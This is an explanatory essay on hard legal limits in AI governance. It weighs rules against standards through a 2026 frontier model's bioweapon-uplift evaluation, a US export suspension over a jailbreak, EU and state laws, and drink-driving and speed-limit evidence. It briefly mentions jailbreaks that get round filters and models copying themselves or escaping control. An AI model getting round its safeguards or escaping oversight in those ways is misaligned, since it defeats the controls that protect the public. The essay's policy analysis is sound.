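# Hard legal limits as a last resort in the governance of AI

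## What a hard legal limit is and what it backs up

A hard legal limit is a binding law that forbids a defined act whatever its benefits in the particular case, as the prohibition of biological weapons does. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), campaigners call such limits red lines. A few are already in force. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans several uses of AI outright. Most AI governance relies instead on safety policies that companies write and apply themselves, and on flexible oversight, in which public authorities use discretion to judge each system or use by its circumstances, under general duties. Many supporters of hard limits accept that arrangement for everyday matters and want the law to add a backstop, a safeguard for when the earlier ones have failed. People disagree about which acts, if any, the law should forbid in this way.

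### A model that could help a novice make a weapon

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing the model, concludes that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. The test results behind that judgement were mixed. On two long virology exercises, in which a model must plan how to obtain a dangerous virus from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis firms, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. The summary states the judgement more firmly than a later passage, where the company finds it hard to say with full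 confidence whether the model crosses the threshold and applies the matching protections as a precaution. These include access checks, filters that block dangerous requests, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws in the protections. With them in place, Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe as low, "but still not negligible", and released the model.

The company's own policy was the closest thing to a rule that might have stopped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, matches dangerous capabilities with safeguards. For this capability it calls for strong protections but does not rule out release. It also commits the company to publish its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so weighing the two is part of the design. A separate column lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep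 catastrophic risk reliably low, but Anthropic declines to commit to those measures unilaterally. It cites a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one paused while others continued. The company can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. Some revisions made the thresholds more precise, so frequent changes do not prove that the policy has weakened, but a promise the company can amend gives outsiders only limited assurance.

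Regulators can also take a model away quickly, as the US government showed three months before the release of Fable 5.1. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, including to its foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's filters, and the concern was hacking, not biology. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. It added that applying the same test to all developers would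 halt nearly every new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time).

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely basis as a 2018 statute that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Eighteen days later the department lifted the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Officials with this kind of discretion can act within hours on a danger that no legislator foresaw. They can also lift restrictions just as quickly, and a company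 cannot know beforehand what will trigger them. Anthropic's position was that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a clear and fair statutory process.

European law sets out similar discretion in a published text. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as the AI Act Service Desk gives it, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It may first open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Providers can therefore know the procedure in advance, but not what the Commission will decide about a given model.

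The last layer would be a statute that forbids the release, and there is little precedent for one. *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. It plainly covers the novice, but it covers people who help only if they knowingly assist a foreign state or an organisation. That hardly describes a company that sells a general-purpose model and tries to block such requests.

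New York came closer with the original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the bar, which had not yet taken effect, and aligned the act with California's law, under which developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both states now require developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risk, but neither law forbids them to release a model that poses such a risk.

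### What makes a limit hard

A hard legal limit differs from the other instruments discussed here because it combines three features. It is binding, so those subject to it cannot withdraw. Its content is specified in advance, so people can know what it forbids before they act. And it applies even if someone shows that the benefits outweighed the harm in their case. Anthropic's policy lacks the first feature. Article 93 is ultimately binding but leaves the decision about any one model to the Commission. The original New York bar was binding and put a number on the harm, but the word "unreasonable" would have let a developer argue that its model's benefits made the risk acceptable. Legal economists call a law a rule if its content is settled before people act, and a standard if its content is settled when a case is judged.

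Lawmakers or an agency weigh the harms and benefits of an activity once, when they set a hard limit on it. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) gives ordinary product bans as examples. The US Food and Drug Administration banned powdered gloves after concluding that they posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. A hospital cannot reopen that decision by showing that its own staff use them safely. A hard limit need not concern a catastrophe. Another of the paper's examples, the 1988 ban on lawn darts, came after only a few deaths. The definition of the banned act can also leave room for legitimate work. The biological weapons statute covers possession "for use as a weapon", so a laboratory that keeps a pathogen to develop a vaccine falls outside it without having to prove that its work is beneficial.

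A licensing law differs from a ban because an official can decide to allow the activity, with or without conditions. The June order forbade Anthropic to transfer its models without a licence, though, and for eighteen days the effect was close to a prohibition. A voluntary framework can also be hard to distinguish from licensing. In August 2026 the US administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

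Liability applies after harm has occurred. A company may act as it likes but must compensate those it harms. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that liability is also partly preventive, because the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to take care. But the act remains lawful, and a company may reasonably decide that the expected damages are worth paying.

A fine can act as a price even when the statute defines the conduct as a violation. The amended New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Cooley, the amendment lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. If a penalty is that small compared with the gain from breaking the law,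 and no authority can also order the conduct to stop, a company can in practice pay to continue, and the law does not work as a hard limit.

A moratorium can be as strict as a ban while it lasts, but it ends on a date or when some condition is met, so those under it have reason to keep preparing for its end. According to Randolph and Rotenberg, the Council of Europe's AI treaty urges countries to consider "moratoriums or bans" on AI systems incompatible with human rights, which leaves them to choose between a temporary prohibition and a permanent one.

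### Two meanings of "backstop"

Engineers who do not trust any single barrier use several, an approach called defence in depth. Anthropic designs its filters this way, and its published plans describe access controls, live screening of requests and answers, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Each layer is meant to catch what got past the one before. A legal backstop adds a layer outside the company that does little from day to day but matters when the others have failed.

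People also use "backstop" for a law that applies only to the very worst acts. That describes the law's scope, whereas a backstop in the engineering sense is defined by its place in a sequence, and a law can have either property without the other. The biological weapons statute covers only extreme acts. If Anthropic's filters failed and the model coached a novice through making a weapon, the statute would allow prosecutors to charge the novice, if the police found out in time, but it would not take the model offline or stop the next user. Article 93, by contrast, lets the Commission step in after a provider has failed to put things right, with powers up to and including a recall. Those powers are not confined to catastrophic dangers and also cover breaches of the provider's ordinary duties, such as those on technical documentation.

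A law can take over from a failed safeguard only if it doesn't depend on the thing that failed, and this condition is hard to meet. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September model in-house, with outside testers adding to them, and under the amended New York law the regulator will receive summaries of assessments that developers make themselves. If a statute forbade the release of any model its developer had found able to help a novice build a weapon, and the developer's tests missed that capability, the company's policy and the statute would fail together, for the same reason. Such a law would also give the developer a motive not to test too thoroughly. A backstop would need someone other than the developer who can detect the breach, and the power to stop it.

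### Whom a limit binds and what it forbids

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and a law might intervene at any of them. Most proposals for hard limits apply to the developer that trains a model, the deployer that builds it into a product or service, or the user. Hard limits can also bind governments. Some American cities have banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, and a treaty against autonomous weapons would bind the governments that joined it.

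A hard legal limit on AI can prohibit a use, a behaviour or a capability. A use prohibition bans something people do with AI. The standard example is social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct, which the law forbids deployers and users to do with AI even if the software is capable of it. A behaviour prohibition bans something an AI system does, such as copying itself without human approval. Since a court cannot punish software, the developer has the duty to build a system that will not do it even when a user asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that developers should have to prove this before release, but concedes that for many current language models they probably cannot. A capability prohibition bans building or possessing a system that can do certain things, whether or not it ever does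 them. Bills to outlaw superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, are of this type.

The choice would have determined whether the September model could stay on the market. A ban on use, which is roughly what the weapons statute is, would leave both versions available and punish only people who misuse them. A ban on behaviour would forbid the model from ever giving a novice working help with a weapon. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the company is right, every release of such a model would risk breaking a strict behaviour ban, and a cautious developer would have to treat it as a ban on release. A ban on the capability would remove the model altogether, including the version that vetted biologists use for legitimate research.

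Lawmakers have to decide which acts to forbid outright and which to leave to judgement. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a case for red lines by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, proposes prohibition where the harm is inherent in a system's purpose and no safeguard is sufficient, and better design or oversight where those can reduce the harm. This test works well for social scoring but badly for the September model. Nobody built that model to make weapons, and its safeguards do reduce the danger, but a single failure of those safeguards could contribute to mass death. A test based only on purpose would leave such a model to flexible oversight, however bad the worst case, but judging by the worst case alone would forbid a great deal of useful biology.

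## Rules and standards

Legislators who regulate roads, pollution or banks also have to decide what to forbid outright and what to leave to judgement. Legal economists developed a general account of that choice, based on the costs of writing, following and enforcing a law, decades before anyone applied it to AI. A hard legal limit has to be a rule, or something very close to one, so hard limits work well under the same conditions as other rules.

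### When a law gets its content

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided, although people often think the difference is that rules are precise and standards are vague. When a legislature sets a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, it decides how fast is too fast before anyone drives. If it instead sets a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver was going too fast on a particular day.

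Kaplow compares rules and standards at three stages of a law. The first is promulgation, when lawmakers write it. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to find out which conduct is dangerous and set a limit. In the second stage, people choose how to act, perhaps after paying for legal advice. A rule is usually easier for them because they can look up the answer, whereas under a standard they have to predict what a court will think. The third stage is enforcement. A court applying a rule needs only the facts, such as whether a car was going faster than 55 miles per hour, while a court applying a standard must also work out what the law requires on those facts.

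Kaplow uses hazardous chemicals to illustrate how the costs of rules and standards differ. A legislature could adopt a rule that lists the substances nobody may put in a landfill, or a standard that forbids any disposal that creates an unreasonable danger. Writing the list requires research on how toxic each chemical is and how it moves through soil, but a dry cleaner with a barrel of used solvent can then check it in minutes, and a court has only to establish what was in the barrel. Under the standard, the legislature saves the research, but the dry cleaner must do its own or guess, and the court must hear experts. If thousands of dry cleaners discard the same solvent in the same way, they duplicate one another's research. For a compound that one laboratory uses once, in odd conditions, an official study would probably be wasted. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, uniform conduct,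 and standards to conduct that is rare and varied.

A standard can sometimes be easier to follow than a rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, considers a manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law permits disposal "where reasonable", the firm has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives. If the law requires only what is commercially reasonable, the firm can copy what others in its trade do, which may be easier than learning a complicated rule. However, this works only if the trade has an established practice, and copying that practice is only as safe as the practice itself.

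Korobkin extends Kaplow's account to cover change over time. A safety device may be too expensive to require one year and cheap the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it will then be wrong until somebody amends it, while a standard that requires them to install any device worth its cost will be right in both years. Where technology changes quickly, lawmakers may have to pay repeatedly to redraft a rule.

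### When the extra drafting pays

The comparison of costs comes down to one inequality. A rule is cheaper overall when

extra drafting cost < number of cases × saving per case.

A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, whether or not it ends in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on a chemical costs $9 million more to draft than a standard because of the research, but saves an average of $45,000 per case in legal advice, testing and expert evidence. The rule breaks even at 200 cases. With 1,000 cases, it saves $45 million, or $36 million after the extra drafting cost. With 20 cases, it saves $900,000, so the standard would have been $8.1 million cheaper.

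The inequality assumes that people behave the same way under either law, but Kaplow argues that they often do not. Advice about a standard is expensive, so some people will guess instead, and take either needless precautions or too few. When a rule is cheaper to look up, more people learn what it requires and are more likely to comply. If the rule's content is sound, this is an advantage of rules beyond the saving per case.

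Kaplow's framework treats information about compliance costs as something a lawmaker can buy. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, examine the case in which only the regulated firms know those costs. Their main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. If the regulator first requires only that banks take due care, it can learn from their choices which requirements are affordable. This works fairly well with many small banks, since no single bank can sway the outcome. But a bank that is large relative to the market has a reason to do less than it could, so that the eventual requirement will be lenient.

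This strategy works best for the large firm when late changes are expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution is worth $10 million to the public and would cost the firm $6 million at the start but $11 million if added later. The firm skips the precaution. By the time the regulator judges the case, adding it would cost more than it is worth, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits does not require it. A rule announced at the outset would have secured a net gain of $4 million. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a strict standard can lose its credibility in such conditions, and that a regulator may do better to commit to a rule first. They also find that a standard can be the better choice when the regulator is very unsure what to require, because even a firm's strategic behaviour can give the regulator some information.

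*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a small number of firms build frontier AI systems, which makes their work relatively legible to the law. It also makes each firm large relative to the market. A developer that has already trained a model and signed up customers can truthfully tell a regulator that withdrawing it would be very costly. In the theoretical model, rules are immune to this posturing, but the model assumes that the regulator enforces whatever rule it announced. Real legislatures can change their minds, as New York's did about its bar on risky releases.

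### Laws that catch too much or too little

A rule drafted in advance will not fit every case. It is over-inclusive if it forbids harmless acts and under-inclusive if it permits harmful ones. When Utah lowered its blood-alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05%, the American Beverage Institute, a restaurant trade group, objected that a 120-pound woman could exceed it after a single drink, according to Insurance Journal's *Fewer Crashes After Utah Sets Nation's Strictest DUI Law, Study Shows* (2022). Many drivers just over the limit would have got home safely, while an exhausted driver at 0.04% is under it and may be more dangerous than they are.

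Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question from its timing. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, and a court can apply a standard crudely by looking at only one or two facts. Montana's present speed law, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, is a fairly detailed rule. It sets a limit of 25 miles per hour in urban districts and, on ordinary highways, 70 by day and 65 by night. A driver may go 10 miles per hour over the limit to overtake in a marked passing zone on a two-lane road. Each refinement removes some over- or under-inclusion but makes the law harder to write and learn. Someone who prefers a ten-factor standard to a one-line rule because it fits better may only be preferring the more complex law.

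A rule with written exceptions, like the one for overtaking, is still a rule, because drivers can read the exceptions beforehand. A presumptive rule is looser. It applies unless there are strong reasons to set it aside, and nobody has listed all of those reasons. Korobkin gives the example of a speed limit that courts occasionally waive for a driver who swerved past another car or was taking a sick friend to hospital. If courts rarely do this, the limit still works much like a rule, but as unpredictable exceptions multiply, it turns into a standard, even if the posted limit stays the same. A standard can also become more like a rule. If one court holds that a flat without heating is uninhabitable and later courts treat that as settled, the vague duty to provide habitable housing now includes a rule about heating.

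The European Union uses a presumptive rule to decide which AI models carry extra duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the legal triggers in Article 51 of the AI Act. The best known is a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of a model above that threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The paper says that rules need specific triggers like this to mean anything, but that overspecification "can prove a trap" as technology and society change. If developers find ways to make models more capable without larger training runs, the threshold will miss models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

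A presumptive ban would not be a hard legal limit if an official could make an exception because of the benefits of a particular release, since the official would again be judging each case. The ban would still put the burden of proof on the developer, which could matter a good deal when the evidence is as mixed as Anthropic's virology results were.

Even an absolute rule requires some judgment to apply. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, so somebody has to decide. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on what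 the rule is for. His example is a working army truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out.

A ban on models that help novices make biological weapons would have the same structure. A model that coaches a beginner through each step falls in the core, while one that summarises a published virology paper or corrects a student's laboratory technique falls in the penumbra. Rules can still be useful, since most people at the gate of Hart's park know whether they are driving a car. But drafters cannot settle every case in advance, and a regulated company will often have a reasonable argument that its case falls in the penumbra.

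### Evidence from drink-driving and speed laws

A fixed blood-alcohol limit is about as clear a rule as a legislature can write. In American law it is a "per se" limit, so driving over it is an offence even if the driver seems sober and drives without error. According to the National District Attorneys Association (2023), Utah became the first state to lower its limit from 0.10% to 0.08% in 1983, and was later the first to adopt 0.05%. The governor signed the 0.05% limit into law in March 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018.

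Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) studied the change for the US road safety agency in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law*. They took monthly state crash records from 2010 to 2019, projected the earlier trend forward, and compared it with what happened after the law passed and after it took effect.

| Change compared with the projected trend | Passed but not yet in force (21 months) | In force (12 months) |
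|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile driven | −11.5%* | −9.6%* |
| Crashes per mile with a driver who tested positive for alcohol | −5.8% | −8.9%* |
| Crashes per mile with a driver above 0.08% | −23.3%* | −13.7% |
| Share of drivers testing positive for alcohol | −6.8% | −14.6%* |
| Share of drivers above 0.05% | −22.7%* | −22.5%* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Road deaths fell from 281 in 2016 to 248 in 2019, although people drove more. Deaths per mile driven fell by 18.3%, compared with 5.9% in the rest of the country. Opponents had predicted a wave of arrests and damage to restaurants and tourism. Arrests of adult drivers for exceeding the limit were slightly lower in 2019 (8,512) than in 2016 (8,828), and alcohol sales and tourism kept growing. But Insurance Journal reports that drink-driving arrests rose from 76 to 84 per 100,000 residents between the last quarter of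 2018 and the last quarter of 2019, though arrests had dipped in 2018. In a state survey, 22.1% of drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging transport before they went out.

These results fit the idea that people adjust to a clear number, but other explanations fit some of them too. Total crashes fell about as much as crashes involving alcohol, and a lower alcohol limit should do little to stop sober drivers from crashing, so something else was probably also making Utah's roads safer. The falling share of drivers with alcohol in their blood is better evidence, because a general improvement in road safety would not by itself change that share. Much of the improvement also came before the law took effect. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to news coverage and to drivers who thought the new limit was already in force, as 26.6% of drinkers did in 2018. That is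 plausible, but it would mean that publicity caused part of the improvement. They could not control for changes such as new driver-assistance technology, they had only one year of data before the pandemic disrupted traffic, and people in Utah drink less than people in most states. They do note that the reductions were at least as large as earlier research on lower limits had found or predicted.

The larger difficulty in using the study to compare rules with standards is that Utah had a rule both before and after the change, so the study mostly compares a strict limit with a less strict one. It offers evidence about standards only for drivers with blood alcohol between 0.05% and 0.08%. Before the change, police could arrest these drivers if they judged them visibly impaired, and afterwards the reading alone was enough. Arrests in that band rose, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that officers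 may previously have hesitated to arrest anyone below the old limit.

Montana, by contrast, began in 1955 to require only that drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed, as KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit* recounts. The national speed limit interrupted this law in 1974, and Montana returned to it in 1995. At about eight o'clock on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and nearly empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders.

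The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) overturned the conviction. The state's attorney general could not tell the judges what speed would have been reasonable at that spot. Asked what speed a driver could safely assume was legal in a new car, on a clear day, on a dry and quiet interstate, he said it depended on the place and, ultimately, on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, with no guidelines on what speed broke the law. The statute listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road, but not how to weigh them. The court held that the statute was too vague to support a criminal charge, because drivers could not know what it forbade and officers could enforce it as they pleased. The vote was four to three, and the legislature adopted numerical limits the next year.

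The decision is limited to criminal punishment for speed alone, under American constitutional law. The Montana Supreme Court left the state's laws against reckless and careless driving untouched, and those are also standards. The later statute sets a numerical maximum but still requires drivers below it to keep to a reasonable and prudent speed, so a driver doing 60 in a snowstorm can break the law.

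Montana's experience shows that a standard can leave both the public and the police unable to say what is legal, even in an activity as familiar as driving. It does not show that numerical speed limits save lives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* gives 215 road deaths for 1995, then 198, 261 and at least 223 over the next three years. Deaths fell in the first full year without a numerical daytime limit and rose by 63 in the second, under the same law. These counts are not adjusted for how much people drove, and swings this large could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. The article also mentions a Montana State University study that found no major correlation between rising speeds and deaths or accident rates.

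### Counting disasters or counting decisions

A standard gets its content when somebody judges a case. If the first case is a catastrophe caused by AI, the judgment comes after the deaths that the law was meant to prevent, and punishing the developer cannot undo them. This counts against standards for AI, even though Kaplow's result seems at first to favor them over hard limits. Standards are supposed to be cheaper when events are rare and varied, and AI catastrophes would be rare and could take forms as different as an engineered epidemic and an attack on a power grid.

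This objection overlooks that a standard can get its content after an act but before any harm. The patrolman stopped Stanko because of how he drove, when nobody had been hurt. An AI regulator could likewise judge a model before its release or soon after, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Prior approval would settle what the law requires of each developer and model before release, but officials would have to investigate each case afresh, as under any standard. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that apply only after an injury, such as liability, and for releases that no one can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. It is weaker against a regulator that watches closely and acts early.

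Another reply is that a rule's worth depends on how many cases it applies to, not on how many catastrophes occur. Utah's alcohol limit applies to every trip by every driver, not just to those that ended in the 225 fatal crashes of 2019. Similarly, an AI law would apply to decisions to train or release a model, nearly all of which would end without disaster. If ten developers each made six such decisions a year, there would be 60 cases a year, and the $9 million rule from the earlier example would pay for itself during the fourth year.

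That helps, but less than it seems to. If technical change makes the rule obsolete after two years, it will have governed only 120 cases and saved $5.4 million, and lawmakers will have to pay for a new one. The number of cases also depends on whom the law binds. A law that covers every business that adapts a frontier model for its own product may pass 200 cases very quickly, but one that covers only the largest training runs may never reach that number. Counting decisions also shows only how often a case arises, not how much the cases differ. Two drivers at 0.06% are alike in the respect that matters to the law, but two frontier models may differ in what they can do, how well their filters work and who has access to them, so a rule that suits one may be wrong for the other.

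The size of the possible harm affects the calculation more than the number of cases does. A rule that reduced the chance of one $1 billion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $10 million in expectation, more than the whole extra cost of drafting it, even if it saved nothing in legal fees. But a badly drafted rule could block a model whose medical uses are worth far more than $9 million. At these stakes, the cost of drafting and advice hardly matters, and the choice between a rule and a standard depends on whether lawmakers can identify the dangerous act in advance without also prohibiting a great many valuable ones.

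A numerical limit works for drink-driving because blood alcohol is easy to measure, anyone can check it on the spot, and the risk of a crash rises with it in nearly all drivers. AI has no equally good number yet. The amount of computation used in training is easy to define, but its link to danger weakens as methods change. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to what lawmakers care about, but their results can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's were in September. A legislature could instead forbid the release of any model that an independent laboratory has not tested. That rule would be workable because it is easy to establish whether a test took place, and it would apply to very different models in the same way. But it would be under-inclusive in the case that matters most, because a developer could comply and still release a model whose danger the test had missed.

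## Oversight that adjusts to context

Under flexible oversight, a supervisor who has no reliable measure of danger can still base a decision on what a system does, who relies on it and what happens when it fails. This is an advantage for most decisions about AI, because the danger depends more on the setting in which a system is used than on its software.

### Why most decisions suit judgement

A chatbot that sorts complaints for an online clothing shop can make many mistakes without doing much harm. If a hospital uses a similar chatbot to help with diagnosis, the same mistakes could kill someone. A law that permitted or banned the chatbot itself would either allow the dangerous use or block the harmless one. Lawmakers could ban only the dangerous use, but they would have to define it precisely enough to spare the harmless ones, and a technology with thousands of uses would require many such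 definitions. Kaplow's analysis likewise favours standards where conduct varies a great deal.

Bans also prevent regulators from gathering the evidence that would show whether the bans were justified. If a regulator lets a hospital try the diagnostic chatbot under supervision, it learns how often the chatbot errs and whether doctors catch the errors, and it can then tighten the conditions or end the trial.

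Officials with discretion can also respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, and they can do so faster than most legislatures could rewrite a list of forbidden acts. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and by mid-June US officials had restricted two of the company's models.

This is a case for judging most decisions individually. The case is weaker when a single mistake would be too severe to learn from, or when no context could make the act acceptable.

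### Britain's principles and their limits

The UK government built its policy on this reasoning in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and used the contrast between the shop's chatbot and the hospital's as an example. The white paper set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It proposed no new AI regulator, so existing bodies, such as those for data protection, financial services and workplace safety, would interpret the principles in their own fields with the powers they already had. At first they would have no legal duty to do so, because the government wanted to be able to adjust the scheme quickly.

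Under this arrangement, the regulators who decide know the field. A financial regulator already understands how a wrongly refused loan affects a customer, while a general AI regulator would have to learn this. But some problems arise before a system is used in any particular field. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement after the Mythos announcement, according to techieray's *Top 10 Enforcement Patterns*. Financial regulators can press banks to prepare for attacks, but they do not decide whether a developer may release a model that makes those attacks easier.

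Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights examined how the UK regulates AI in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee said in its announcement of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that UK law applies mainly when somebody deploys a system, so responsibility falls more on the user than on the designer. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release, or to stop the release if they think the risk unacceptable. The AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced models, has no statutory powers, and developers deal with it only if they choose to.

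The Committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a fault. Because no single body coordinates the many regulators, some people harmed by AI get no redress. The Committee's evidence was mostly about discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, including cases of software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline, so it has little bearing on engineered epidemics. However, regulators lack the power to test a system and stop its release, and they would need that same power to act against a model that could cause a catastrophe.

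The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a statute that would leave room for judgement, with light duties for low-risk systems, prior approval for some high-risk ones and a single AI regulator. The statute would prohibit outright only uses incompatible with human rights. The committee suggested subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as candidates, subject to public consultation. "Inappropriate" is a standard, so the consultation would have to settle what it means before the ban could work as a hard limit.

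The Committee asked the government to act immediately. It said ministers had so far concentrated on what AI could do for economic growth, though they had also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security. British regulators cannot stop a release until Parliament gives them the power to do so.

### Principles first, rules later

The British scheme combined general principles with regulators who could not look inside the companies that build AI. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a much more demanding version for frontier developers. They place legal requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, to specific rules, such as following a named testing protocol. A government should choose a point on the spectrum for each requirement separately, and may change it later.

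The upper limit on how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details depends on who has the expertise, how often the details will need updating, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the body that does it.

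Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023, and the answers differ:

| Practice | How specific the law should be | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A company policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Rather abstract for now | Capability thresholds are new, experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and most of the expertise is inside the companies |
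| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Good security depends on details of each system, but national security agencies know a great deal that carries over |
| Reporting information about models to government and the public | Quite specific | Governments know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |

Overall, they advise starting with principles, supervising closely, and urgently building regulators' expertise. Rules should become more common as knowledge grows. They envision intrusive supervision. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Outside experts would test models and audit companies, regulators could order changes, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

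Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and started moving towards principles in the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note, though, that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry did.

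### Company-written frameworks in California and New York

California and New York have enacted something close to the first part of that advice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and release reports.

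Both laws, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), require every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The laws treat a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the incident would result from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

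When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card like the one Anthropic published in September. The company also sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

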